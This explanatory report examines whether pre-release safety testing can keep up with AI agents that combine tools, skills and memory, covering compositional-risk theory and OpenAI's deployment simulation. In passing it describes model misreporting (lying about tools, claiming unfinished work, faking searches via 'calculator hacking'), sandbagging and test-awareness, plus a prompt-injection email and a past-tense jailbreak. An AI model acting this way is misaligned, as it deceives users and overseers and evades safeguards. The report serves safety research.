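# Can safety measures before release keep up with AI agents that combine capabilities at scale?

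## What is tested before release, and what agents combine afterwards

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, calling tools and acting on the results. For example, an agent can file an expense claim rather than just explain how to file one, as a chatbot would. Before developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI release a new model, they test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and how it responds when a user asks for something harmful. This testing is called pre-deployment evaluation. After release, companies and individual users connect the model to their own files, to software that strangers wrote and to other agents. This is called composition, and it lets the combined parts do what none of them does alone. Composition is most of what makes agents useful, but it can also produce harm from parts that each passed a safety check.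 That possibility is called compositional risk.

### How an agent is built

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open files and retains nothing between calls. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it becomes an agent only inside a layer of software, called the harness, that supplies at least memory and tools. The harness sends the prompt to the model, the model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This core loop repeats until the task is finished. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) lists other parts of the harness, including context management, which selects the files and rules that enter the model's limited working text, and permissions, which determine which commands need a person's approval.

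Definitions of the harness differ in what they include. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) separates the harness from the environment, the task world in which the agent acts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses "harness" only for instructions and guardrails, and treats the model, tools and environment as separate components. Under either definition, an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

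Anthropic gives the everyday example of an agent asked to submit expenses from photographs of business-trip receipts. The model plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, choose a category and submit the expense through the company's system. It can read the receipts by itself, but it needs a tool to file them, here a connection to the expense software. The harness might contain an instruction to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never to submit without confirmation. The company's system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it asks the user whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. The user agrees, and the agent reads the policy, revises its plan and continues. By the end, the task has combined photographs, a financial system and an internal document that nobody had planned to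 use at the start.

Users can extend an agent with skills, which are installable folders of instructions and code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes one for filling in PDF forms. At startup the agent has only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task seems to call for the PDF skill, the agent opens its main file, then a second file about forms, and it can run a bundled script that extracts the form's fields. Anthropic describes skills as "composable", and in December 2025 it published the format as an open standard. It warns that a malicious skill can direct an agent to send data out. It advises users to audit any skill from a less-trusted source before using it, which leaves one of the safety checks to whoever installs the skill.

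Memory is also assembled in pieces. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves notes on what it learns about a user's preferences and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of every session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. When space runs short in a long session, it summarizes the conversation, and detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A rule the user typed at the start can then be missing from the model's working text hours later, unless the user also put it in a permanent file.

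### What developers check before release

Developers publish their test results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5 opens with dangerous capabilities: whether the model could help make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer systems, or speed up AI research. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having capabilities relevant to making known weapons but not novel ones, partly because it still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model from being rated as capable of helping with novel weapons. These tests examine the model, and specifically what someone could get it to do.

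Tests of behaviour look at what the model tends to do. Anthropic sent Opus 5.5 harmful requests both as single messages and as longer conversations. On single messages, the rate of harmless responses fell slightly compared with the previous model, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. For agents, Anthropic tested the model in Claude Code and in settings where it operates a computer, without the extra safeguards that it applies in production. These tests therefore cover the model together with a harness that the developer chose. Leaving out the safeguards makes them stricter than real use, but they are also narrower, because they can't include the skills and connections that customers will add after release.

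In red-teaming, people or automated attackers deliberately try to make an AI system fail. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can adapt to the particular system it is testing, whether that is a bare model or a model with its safeguards switched on. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, points out that a red team's findings depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model has. It adds that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

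Safeguards are the filters, classifiers and access rules that developers put around a model, and they are separate from the model itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two releases of the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A test showing that Fable's safeguards are hard to break therefore provides little evidence about the underlying model.

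The release decision comes last, when the developer compares the accumulated evidence with a threshold fixed in advance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. At "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board provides oversight. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to that announcement, "with the right tools and access" Astra can discover previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems, with no human directing it from step to step. This finding describes a model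 combined with tools, although the threshold applies to a model.

Release decisions rest on judgements that can change. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Outsiders have begun to get more access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI brings in four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. Still, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

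All this concerns the few companies that train frontier models. There is much less public evidence about the agents people actually use. The AI Agent Index (2025), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no record of third-party testing. Only four had their own system card. Some developers may test without publishing the results, so these figures don't show exactly how many skipped testing. According to the index, evaluating the model is not enough, because a developer often controls only some of an agent's inputs and processes, and the risks depend on the tools and autonomy the agent is given downstream.

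### Three kinds of composition

The receipts example shows one agent combining capabilities across tools and steps. Reading a policy document and submitting a claim are separate capabilities, and together they get a hotel bill paid. Combining two equally ordinary capabilities, reading an inbox and sending mail, can also cause harm. Anthropic describes an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in material the agent is supposed to process. Neither tool is defective. The harm comes from the whole sequence of the agent's steps, called its trajectory, and an agent that could only read mail could not carry out the instruction.

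Several agents can combine their capabilities when one hands off work to others. If a programmer asks for a new feature, for example, the main agent might send one subagent to read the documentation and another to look for similar code, then write the feature from their findings. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context and returns only a summary of its work. This saves space in the main agent's context, but the main agent then makes the final decision without having seen most of the steps that led to it. Anthropic acknowledges that such workflows are "no longer neatly visible as a single thread of actions" and says it is still exploring ways to coordinate them.

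The widest kind of composition runs across users, sessions and companies. For example, a designer's agent might publish an invoice template on a public website. A week later, a stranger's agent, built on another company's model, fills in the template, and a client's accounting agent reads the invoice and schedules the payment. This chain is harmless, but no participant's records contain all of it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) makes the general point that internal teams have the deepest technical access, outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss, and no single actor has complete visibility. There may be nobody who could have tested for a harmful chain of this kind.

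### What scale adds

The most obvious effect of scale is to increase the number of possible combinations. A catalogue of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Order also matters, because reading a secret and then opening a network connection is different from doing it the other way round. An agent with 20 tools that takes ten steps has 20 to the tenth power possible sequences of calls, about ten trillion, even ignoring what it reads or writes at each step. Nearly all of these are pointless or harmless, so their number doesn't indicate how much harm to expect, but it does mean that testers cannot try them all and have to choose which to test.

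Tests before release can also miss rare failures because they cover far fewer tasks than agents perform afterwards. If a harmful combination occurs once in a million tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 test tasks has a 99% chance of never seeing it, while a service that handles ten million tasks a day would see it about ten times daily. Even 10,000 runs without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. At ten million tasks a day, there could still be as many as 3,000 failures daily. Both calculations assume that the test tasks resemble real ones, which is optimistic when attackers are deliberately looking for the rare case.

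Usage figures for agents alone are harder to find than figures for AI in general. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, based on evidence up to late 2025, but that total includes ordinary chatbots. The AI Agent Index covers 30 agents, of which 20 support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside tools and data, and 24 launched or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025.

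The harness also keeps changing after the test. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* reviews evidence that the same model has different abilities in different harnesses. Developers also increasingly train frontier models within specific harnesses, and *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* concludes that the harness is part of the agent's effective behaviour. A test result from the developer's own harness may therefore carry over poorly to someone else's.

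Even the developer's own harness can change after a model is released. Claude Code has a permission mode in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones, instead of asking the user. Earlier versions started in that mode only on certain subscription plans, but from version 2.1.283 it is the default for all interactive sessions in the terminal and one popular code editor. This may well be an improvement, since Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. But for some users, a routine update changed whether they or a classifier check an action before it happens, without any change to the model.

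### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Bengio and colleagues find that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, and they warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

They give three reasons. First, many benchmarks measure their target badly. A multiple-choice test may reward shortcuts, for instance, and models can underperform in tests compared with other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments. Second, good scores do not guarantee good behaviour with real users. In one study, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving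 unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a system will fail. In another study, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has since become more prominent. Anthropic's auditors examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated tests and found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. For three earlier models the share was between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these figures, criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot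 tell how far to discount the test results.

Most of this evidence comes from single models answering people. It shows that a gap exists, and Bengio and colleagues state that evaluations designed for agents have similar limitations. But the evidence does not measure how much the gap widens when agents combine capabilities. There are four competing views of the gap. The first is that it is structural, based on a proof that safety is not preserved when safe parts combine. The second is that better tests should narrow it, for example through deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with an unreleased model. The third is that it should be managed by releasing agents in stages, and the fourth is that it should be governed at the points where agents interact. These views differ on how often harmless parts combine into harm, whether monitoring can detect this in time, and who has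 the duty and the power to act after release.

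## The view that safe parts cannot certify a whole

On the structural view, testing parts separately can miss dangers in the whole, however careful the testers are and however much time they have. Suppose a developer perfectly tests a tool that reads files and, separately, a tool that sends data over the network. Neither test can reveal that an agent with both tools could send a user's tax return to a stranger, because no agent has both during the tests. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) formalizes this as a theorem that two agents that cannot reach any forbidden capability separately may reach one when they pool their capabilities. (Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods.) Spera concludes that checking components one at a time and then joining them gives no formal guarantee about the whole, however good the components are.

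### The capability hypergraph

A capability graph is a diagram in which each point is something a system can do and each arrow means that one capability is enough to obtain another. For example, an arrow from "open the mailbox" to "read messages" means that any agent able to open the mailbox can read the messages in it.

Spera replaces the arrows with rules that can have several preconditions. A rule is a pair (S, T), where S is a set of required capabilities and T is the set of capabilities they jointly produce. The rule fires only when every member of S is present. A capability hypergraph is a set of capabilities together with rules of this kind.

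The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains A and that no rule can enlarge. To compute it, one starts with A, adds the results of every rule whose preconditions are all present, and repeats until a pass adds nothing. Spera fixes a set F of forbidden capabilities and counts A as safe if cl(A) contains no member of F. The safe region, R(F), is the collection of all safe sets.

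The file and network tools can be described with only three capabilities: "read private files", "send data out" and "private data leaves". The last is forbidden, and a single rule produces it when the other two are both present.

| Starting set | Does the rule fire? | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private files | No, sending is missing | Read private files | Yes |
| Send data out | No, reading is missing | Send data out | Yes |
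| Both | Yes, on the first pass | Both, plus "private data leaves" | No |

Both single-capability sets are in the safe region but their union is not, so the safe region is not closed under union. Spera's proof is this one example, with letters in place of the tools.

A checker that follows only one-to-one dependencies cannot represent the problem. If it draws an arrow from "read private files" to "private data leaves", it will reject every file reader, including those on machines with no network. Without the arrow, it will approve the dangerous combination. More generally, every path through an ordinary graph begins at a single point, so anything reachable from two sets of points together is reachable from at least one of them alone. Spera grants that one can add an artificial point for "reads files and sends data", but somebody has to know about the combination to add it.

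Checking every pair of capabilities would catch this leak, but it would miss others. Suppose the leak also required the agent to read web pages, where an attacker can plant an instruction. Each capability would then be safe alone and in pairs, but all three together would be unsafe.

The harm can also be several steps away from the starting set. Spera gives the harmless example of an agent that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the user's profile. Those lead to searches for flights and hotels, which lead to a price comparison and then to bookings. On the fifth pass the agent can offer a discounted package, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote. No rule connects the two starting capabilities directly to the package, so if the package were forbidden, someone looking only at those capabilities would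 have little reason to suspect that the agent could reach it.

### What is fast to compute and what is not

Computing a closure is fast. For each rule, the algorithm keeps a count of the preconditions still missing. It lowers the count whenever one of them appears and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. Each precondition takes one step, so a hypergraph twice as large takes about twice as long.

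Under these rules, adding capabilities can make a system unsafe but can never make it safe again, so every subset of a safe set is safe. The boundary of the safe region therefore consists of minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one capability is removed. "Read private files" and "send data out" together form such a set. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set.

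Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast method for it. This conflicts with the paper's own algorithm, because one can use it to compute the closure of the whole set, then again with each member left out in turn. A set of ten capabilities needs only eleven runs, and each is fast.

Listing every minimal unsafe set is the hard task, because the list can be enormous. For example, if 40 tools form 20 pairs of interchangeable tools, and a harm needs one tool from each pair, there are 2 to the 20th power, or 1,048,576, minimal unsafe sets, although 41 rules are enough to describe the whole system. A developer who wants a complete list for checking future combinations may never finish it, but can check whether a particular installation is safe by computing a single closure.

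### How common joint dependencies are

The theorem needs only one rule with two preconditions, so it does not show how often such rules occur. Spera looked for them in 900 trajectories from two public benchmarks of agents using several tools, and found at least one such joint dependency in 42.6%. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench, where an automated method inferred the dependencies, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which comes with its own labels.

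A joint dependency is any step that needs several earlier ones together, such as comparing prices after searching for both flights and hotels. The two figures suggest that one-to-one graphs misdescribe a large share of ordinary agent work, which is a reason to prefer hypergraphs. They don't measure the rate of harm or show how many of these joint steps lead to a forbidden outcome.

The result is also provisional. Two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench trajectories by hand and largely agreed with each other, but the automated rule could still over- or undercount. Replication on two further benchmarks was pending when the paper appeared. The follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), attributes the same 42.6% to sessions in a telecom deployment with twelve capabilities, which does not match the original account.

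### How fast combinations multiply

A stronger practical argument is that there are too many combinations to test. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and found 651 that passed an individual check against ten forbidden patterns. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, 45,770,725 triples and about 7.4 billion groups of four. At one minute per test, the pairs would take 147 days and the triples 87 years. Adding one more skill would create another 651 pairs and 211,575 triples.

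Skills are only one part of a harness. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count combinations across memory, instructions (including skills) and tools, in agents that update all three as they work. If each holds 100 items, there are 1,030,000 ways to combine single items from two or all three of them. A new item, which the agent may create itself after release, adds 10,200 more.

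Wang and colleagues describe each skill only by which of eight capabilities it has, such as reading files, sending data or using credentials. Under that description, these numbers overstate the work of checking combinations. Skills with the same capabilities are interchangeable, and eight capabilities can form only 256 different sets, so a table with 256 rows would cover every pair, triple and larger group in the registry. The full number of combinations would need checking only if skills differ in ways that the description leaves out. Wang and colleagues' own audit suggests that they do, since people who read the skills judged most of the flagged combinations not to be real risks.

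### Older results on composition

Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Rules that fire when all their preconditions are present are known in logic as Horn clauses, and van Emden and Kowalski showed in 1976 how to compute their consequences. The follow-up proves that capability hypergraphs are equivalent to propositional Datalog, a simple logical language from database research. In that language, a single rule with two conditions is enough to reproduce the theorem. Wang and colleagues call the theorem an existence proof that does not predict how often the problem arises in real registries.

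An old theorem can still be relevant to people who have ignored it, but the older work also includes partial solutions. Some of these count against Spera's claim that better component design cannot fix the failure.

Computer security researchers met the same problem with non-interference, the requirement that the actions of users with access to secrets make no visible difference to users without that access. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts that in 1987 McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy non-interference but violate it when connected. The remedy was a stricter requirement on the parts, called restrictiveness, which McCullough describes in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990). It limits what users can infer about sensitive information. When systems that meet this requirement are connected, the combined system meets it too, so in this case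 testing the parts does certify the whole.

A registry could do something similar for agents by refusing every skill that can send data out. No combination of its skills could then leak a file over the network, provided that no rule produces network access from something else. But the registry could not offer the expense-filing agent either. Requiring restrictiveness would also rule out useful agents. An agent that reads a user's private mail and then drafts a public reply would probably fail the requirement, even if the user asked for exactly that.

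Whether non-interference survives composition also depends on how the parts are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that it survives when there is no feedback, meaning that no output returns to influence an earlier part. They also gave a method of joining systems that preserves it when there is feedback. Agents run almost entirely on feedback, since every tool result goes back to the model. The no-feedback result therefore seems unlikely to help much with agents, though it might apply to a fixed pipeline in which each agent passes its work forward and receives nothing back.

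*Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) instead starts from the whole system. It aims to prove a property of that system and derive from it the constraints each component must meet. Gong and Qian, in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, found that most problems of joining secure systems optimally are NP-complete, even with very simple access rules. They also found that one can build a secure whole step by step from secure local connections, which reduces the difficulty. So the failure Spera describes rules out one method of certification, testing only whether each part is safe by itself.

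### Known and unknown rules

The strength of the structural argument depends mainly on whether anyone knows the rules. A developer with a complete and correct hypergraph can take the union of everything the agent will have and compute its closure before release, which would immediately reveal the leak in the example. Wang and colleagues built a similar checker that examines the whole set of skills whenever a user installs one, and takes less than a millisecond.

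Rules can also constrain the agent as it works. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a system in which agents can only propose actions. Before committing a proposal, a supervising component checks it against declared invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. The invariants hold even if the agents hallucinate or follow an attacker's hidden instruction.

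Even rules that change are manageable if somebody records the changes. Spera's follow-up uses a method from databases to update only the conclusions a new rule affects, which takes less computation than reworking all of them after every change.

All of these guarantees depend on the rules that people wrote down. Wang and colleagues call a skill "individually safe" if it matches none of their ten patterns, and their checker cannot find patterns outside that list. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* excludes badly specified invariants from its guarantee, because the system will enforce a bad rule exactly as written.

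Good rules are harder to write than the example suggests. The expense agent's job is to read private receipts and send their contents to the company's system. A rule that forbids any agent from both reading private files and sending data is easy to check, but it would ban this agent and other useful ones. The rule people want is more precise, something like "do not send private data to anyone the user did not intend". Checking it requires knowing the recipient, the contents and the request. A list of tools does not include this information, and some of it may not exist until the agent is running.

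The labels can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues assign capabilities by searching each skill's text and code for fixed patterns, and they caution that the results are not ground truth. A skill described as a spreadsheet formatter might open a network connection in a way that no pattern matches. A coding agent that can run any program presents a different problem, because it can already read files and send data with that one tool. The closure therefore marks it unsafe before it is combined with anything.

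The formal model represents safeguards poorly. In it, adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe, but developers often deal with a dangerous combination by adding something, such as a step that asks the user before any message is sent. Representing that step requires rewriting the rule itself. The formal model also ignores the order of the steps, and its rules always fire once their preconditions are present, whereas a language model with both tools may refuse to use them together. A closure therefore gives the outcomes that are possible under the listed rules, but how likely they are depends on the language model and the request.

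Security researchers have known for decades that this question becomes much harder when the system is less fixed. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a user could ever obtain a particular right to a file or other object. They proved that an algorithm can decide this in restricted cases but not in general. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, contrasts this with a specific system from the same year for which the answer takes only linear time. Spera's hypergraph is one of the easy cases because its capabilities and rules form a finite list written down in advance, but an agent that writes new tools or installs skills as it works has no such list.

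One possible compromise is to certify each part under stated assumptions about the others. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes three layers: one for the agent's intent and compliance with policy, one for the state of its environment, and one for whether its actions are feasible. Each layer guarantees, with some probability, what the next one assumes. If each layer's guarantee holds with 99% probability, given that the earlier ones hold, all three hold together with about 97% probability. The proposal leaves open how to estimate those probabilities from real traces, what happens when conditions drift after release, and how to extend the method to several agents, and these questions largely concern cases in which the rules are unknown or changing.

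### Whether testing a few factors is enough

Software testers reply that, even without knowing the rules, they may not need to test every combination if failures depend on only a few conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

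They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, tests of all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls this pattern the interaction rule but warns that it does not guarantee finding every defect.

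The rule saves so much work because one test covers many combinations. Twenty inputs with ten possible values each can be set in 10 to the 20th power ways, but every test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 190 pairs and 4,845 groups of four. Kuhn and colleagues report that one tool covers all pairs of values with 180 tests, and they estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover all groups of four. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. By the same reasoning, a test with 50 skills installed would cover 19,600 triples, so a feasible number of such tests, about 2,300 at perfect efficiency, could cover all 45.8 million triples in the ClawHub sample.

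It is doubtful that this carries over to agents, mainly because an agent may not use every skill it has installed. A conventional program receives all 20 inputs on every run, but an agent with 50 skills may open only two, so the test covers one pair. Zhang and colleagues point out that two items in their self-updating agents can be present together throughout validation and interact only later, when a task uses both. Testers would have to design tasks that make the agent use each combination, which would remove much of the saving.

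Kuhn and colleagues expected the method to work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as agents generally do. The most agent-like system in their review is a planning system that ran spacecraft operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 mission without human intervention. Tests of all pairs found more than 80% of two classes of planning bugs, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. The method also assumes that each input has a small set of possible values, or that testers can group values that behave alike. It is unclear how anyone would do this for the text of a web page or a skill's instructions.

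Randomness increases the number of test runs needed. Many ordinary software faults are deterministic, so a test that contains the right combination finds the fault the first time. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that training a machine learning model is different, because a combination that appears only once in the data may not influence the model at all. Testing agents is similarly difficult because they can behave differently when the same test is repeated. If a combination causes harm in one run out of 100, testers need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating each of the 180 tests that many times would take nearly 54,000 runs.

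Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, provides some direct evidence on how an agent's parts interact by testing all 32 combinations of five components, including planning, tools and memory. On a question-answering benchmark with a small open model, adding up the components' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation in scores. A model with pairwise interactions predicted worse. Liu found one possible three-way interaction but treats it as exploratory. These results fit the idea that high-order effects are uncommon. However, Liu measured average performance, and a rare leak could leave an average almost unchanged. With only 32 data points, interactions would also be hard to detect unless they were large.

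Zhang and colleagues tested whether updates to an agent's memory, instructions and tools that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. None of the updates were written by an attacker. For each pair, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both, and counted a failure only if the first three configurations were safe and the combination was not. Across three benchmarks, they found 43 such failures among 1,411 eligible pairs. They then looked for failures that needed three updates, requiring every single update and every pair to be safe, and found 18 among 716 eligible triples, all of which would have been missed by tests of every pair.

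In the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, 14% of eligible pairs of updates failed, as did 11% of eligible triples. This decline is much gentler than in the medical devices, where only three of the 109 recalls needed more than two conditions. The two results are not directly comparable, since Kuhn and colleagues counted failures that had already occurred, while Zhang and colleagues built their combinations and excluded any update that was unsafe alone. Zhang and colleagues also used a single model, Qwen3-32B, and stopped at three updates, so their results don't show whether failures that need four or five are common. Accidental failures may still turn out to need only small combinations, but an attacker who knows that testers cover every group of three can design an attack that needs four.

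## The view that tests before release can be made realistic enough

The practical reply to the structural view is that the combinations that matter are the ones that occur in use, and that a developer with millions of past conversations already has a good sample of these. The ClawHub sample contains 45.8 million triples of skills, but if users only ever combine a few thousand of them, nobody needs to test the rest. On this view, the evaluation gap is mostly a fault in the tests, and developers can fix it by making the tests resemble what happens after release.

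OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists three faults in conventional tests. They cover only misbehaviour that somebody thought of in advance. Their prompts are unusually difficult or hostile, because testers choose them to provoke failures. And models can often recognise that they are being tested.

Results on difficult prompts can be very misleading about how common a problem is in real use and how much it has improved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues behind OpenAI's announcement, reports that GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of a set of difficult prompts about hate but produced hateful content in only about 38 of every 100,000 replies to real users. For its successor, GPT-5.2, the failure rate on difficult prompts fell almost eightfold, to 2.1%, while the rate in real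 use only halved.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's remedy is deployment simulation. Suppose that GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how often GPT-5.4 will misbehave after replacing it. The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and discards everything that followed.
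2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a grading prompt for each one. A grading model then counts the replies that fit, and their share of all replies is the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases GPT-5.4, it runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

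The fifth step is unusual in safety testing because it checks a numerical prediction. A forecast that GPT-5.4 will lie about its tools in 198 of every 100,000 replies gives OpenAI a number to compare with the actual rate. A red team that finds nothing hasn't predicted how often a model will fail, so it is hard to say afterwards how wrong it was.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including producing content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or sexual material, and dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would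 be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

The forecasts also correlate strongly with the real rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate well.

Predicting whether a problem is about to become more or less common is harder. Williams and colleagues looked at cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for an older test, the difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in its system cards. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any prompt and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the older test 7 out of 10, so much of the advantage comes from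 one category. Still, when extremist content became more than five times as common with GPT-5.4, simulation predicted a rise, while the older test continued to show no failures.

Overall, simulation did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, simulation gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would do better, and they report that the data do not support it. They explain that GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes "no change" a good guess. Simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

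The eight wins are probably the more important ones, since developers mainly want warning of large changes. However, nobody knows before release which categories will change. A developer who sees a large predicted increase has to decide whether it is real or an error in the simulation, and OpenAI concedes that occasional large errors make this difficult. A few of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, show how much the accuracy varied:

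| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method did best on lying about tools, where the rate tripled and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the real rate tripled and ended up 21 times higher than the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

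Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to the test environment. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so the model and its users were the same as in real use, and any remaining mismatch had to come from how OpenAI ran the test. They estimate that the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold in a perfect test environment. They suspect that the main cause was a technical difference between the test system and the live product, which OpenAI has since fixed. This supports the view that developers can repair unrealistic tests, although the fix has not yet been shown to improve forecasts.

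The comparison with the older tests also has a weakness. Williams and colleagues filed their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and replaced them in April after improving the simulation but before looking at the outcomes. With the April forecasts, simulation did better than the difficult prompts in eight of the nine categories where both produced a forecast. They then corrected errors in their inputs, one of which had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. After the corrections, simulation did better in six categories, and they advise against treating the result as confirmatory.

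The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one success so far, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues show that the automated audit would have found it before release. It was the only significant new misbehaviour they know of in these ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, they found no new misbehaviour in real use at rates above roughly one reply in 35,000, assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. Finding one fairly common behaviour in retrospect is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer or subtler one.

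### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their work depends on things outside the conversation. To replay a task in which an agent deleted a file, testers have to restore that file and everything else on the machine to how it was before the task. They could connect the new model to live systems instead, but then the test could cause the kinds of harm it is meant to prevent, such as leaked private data or damage.

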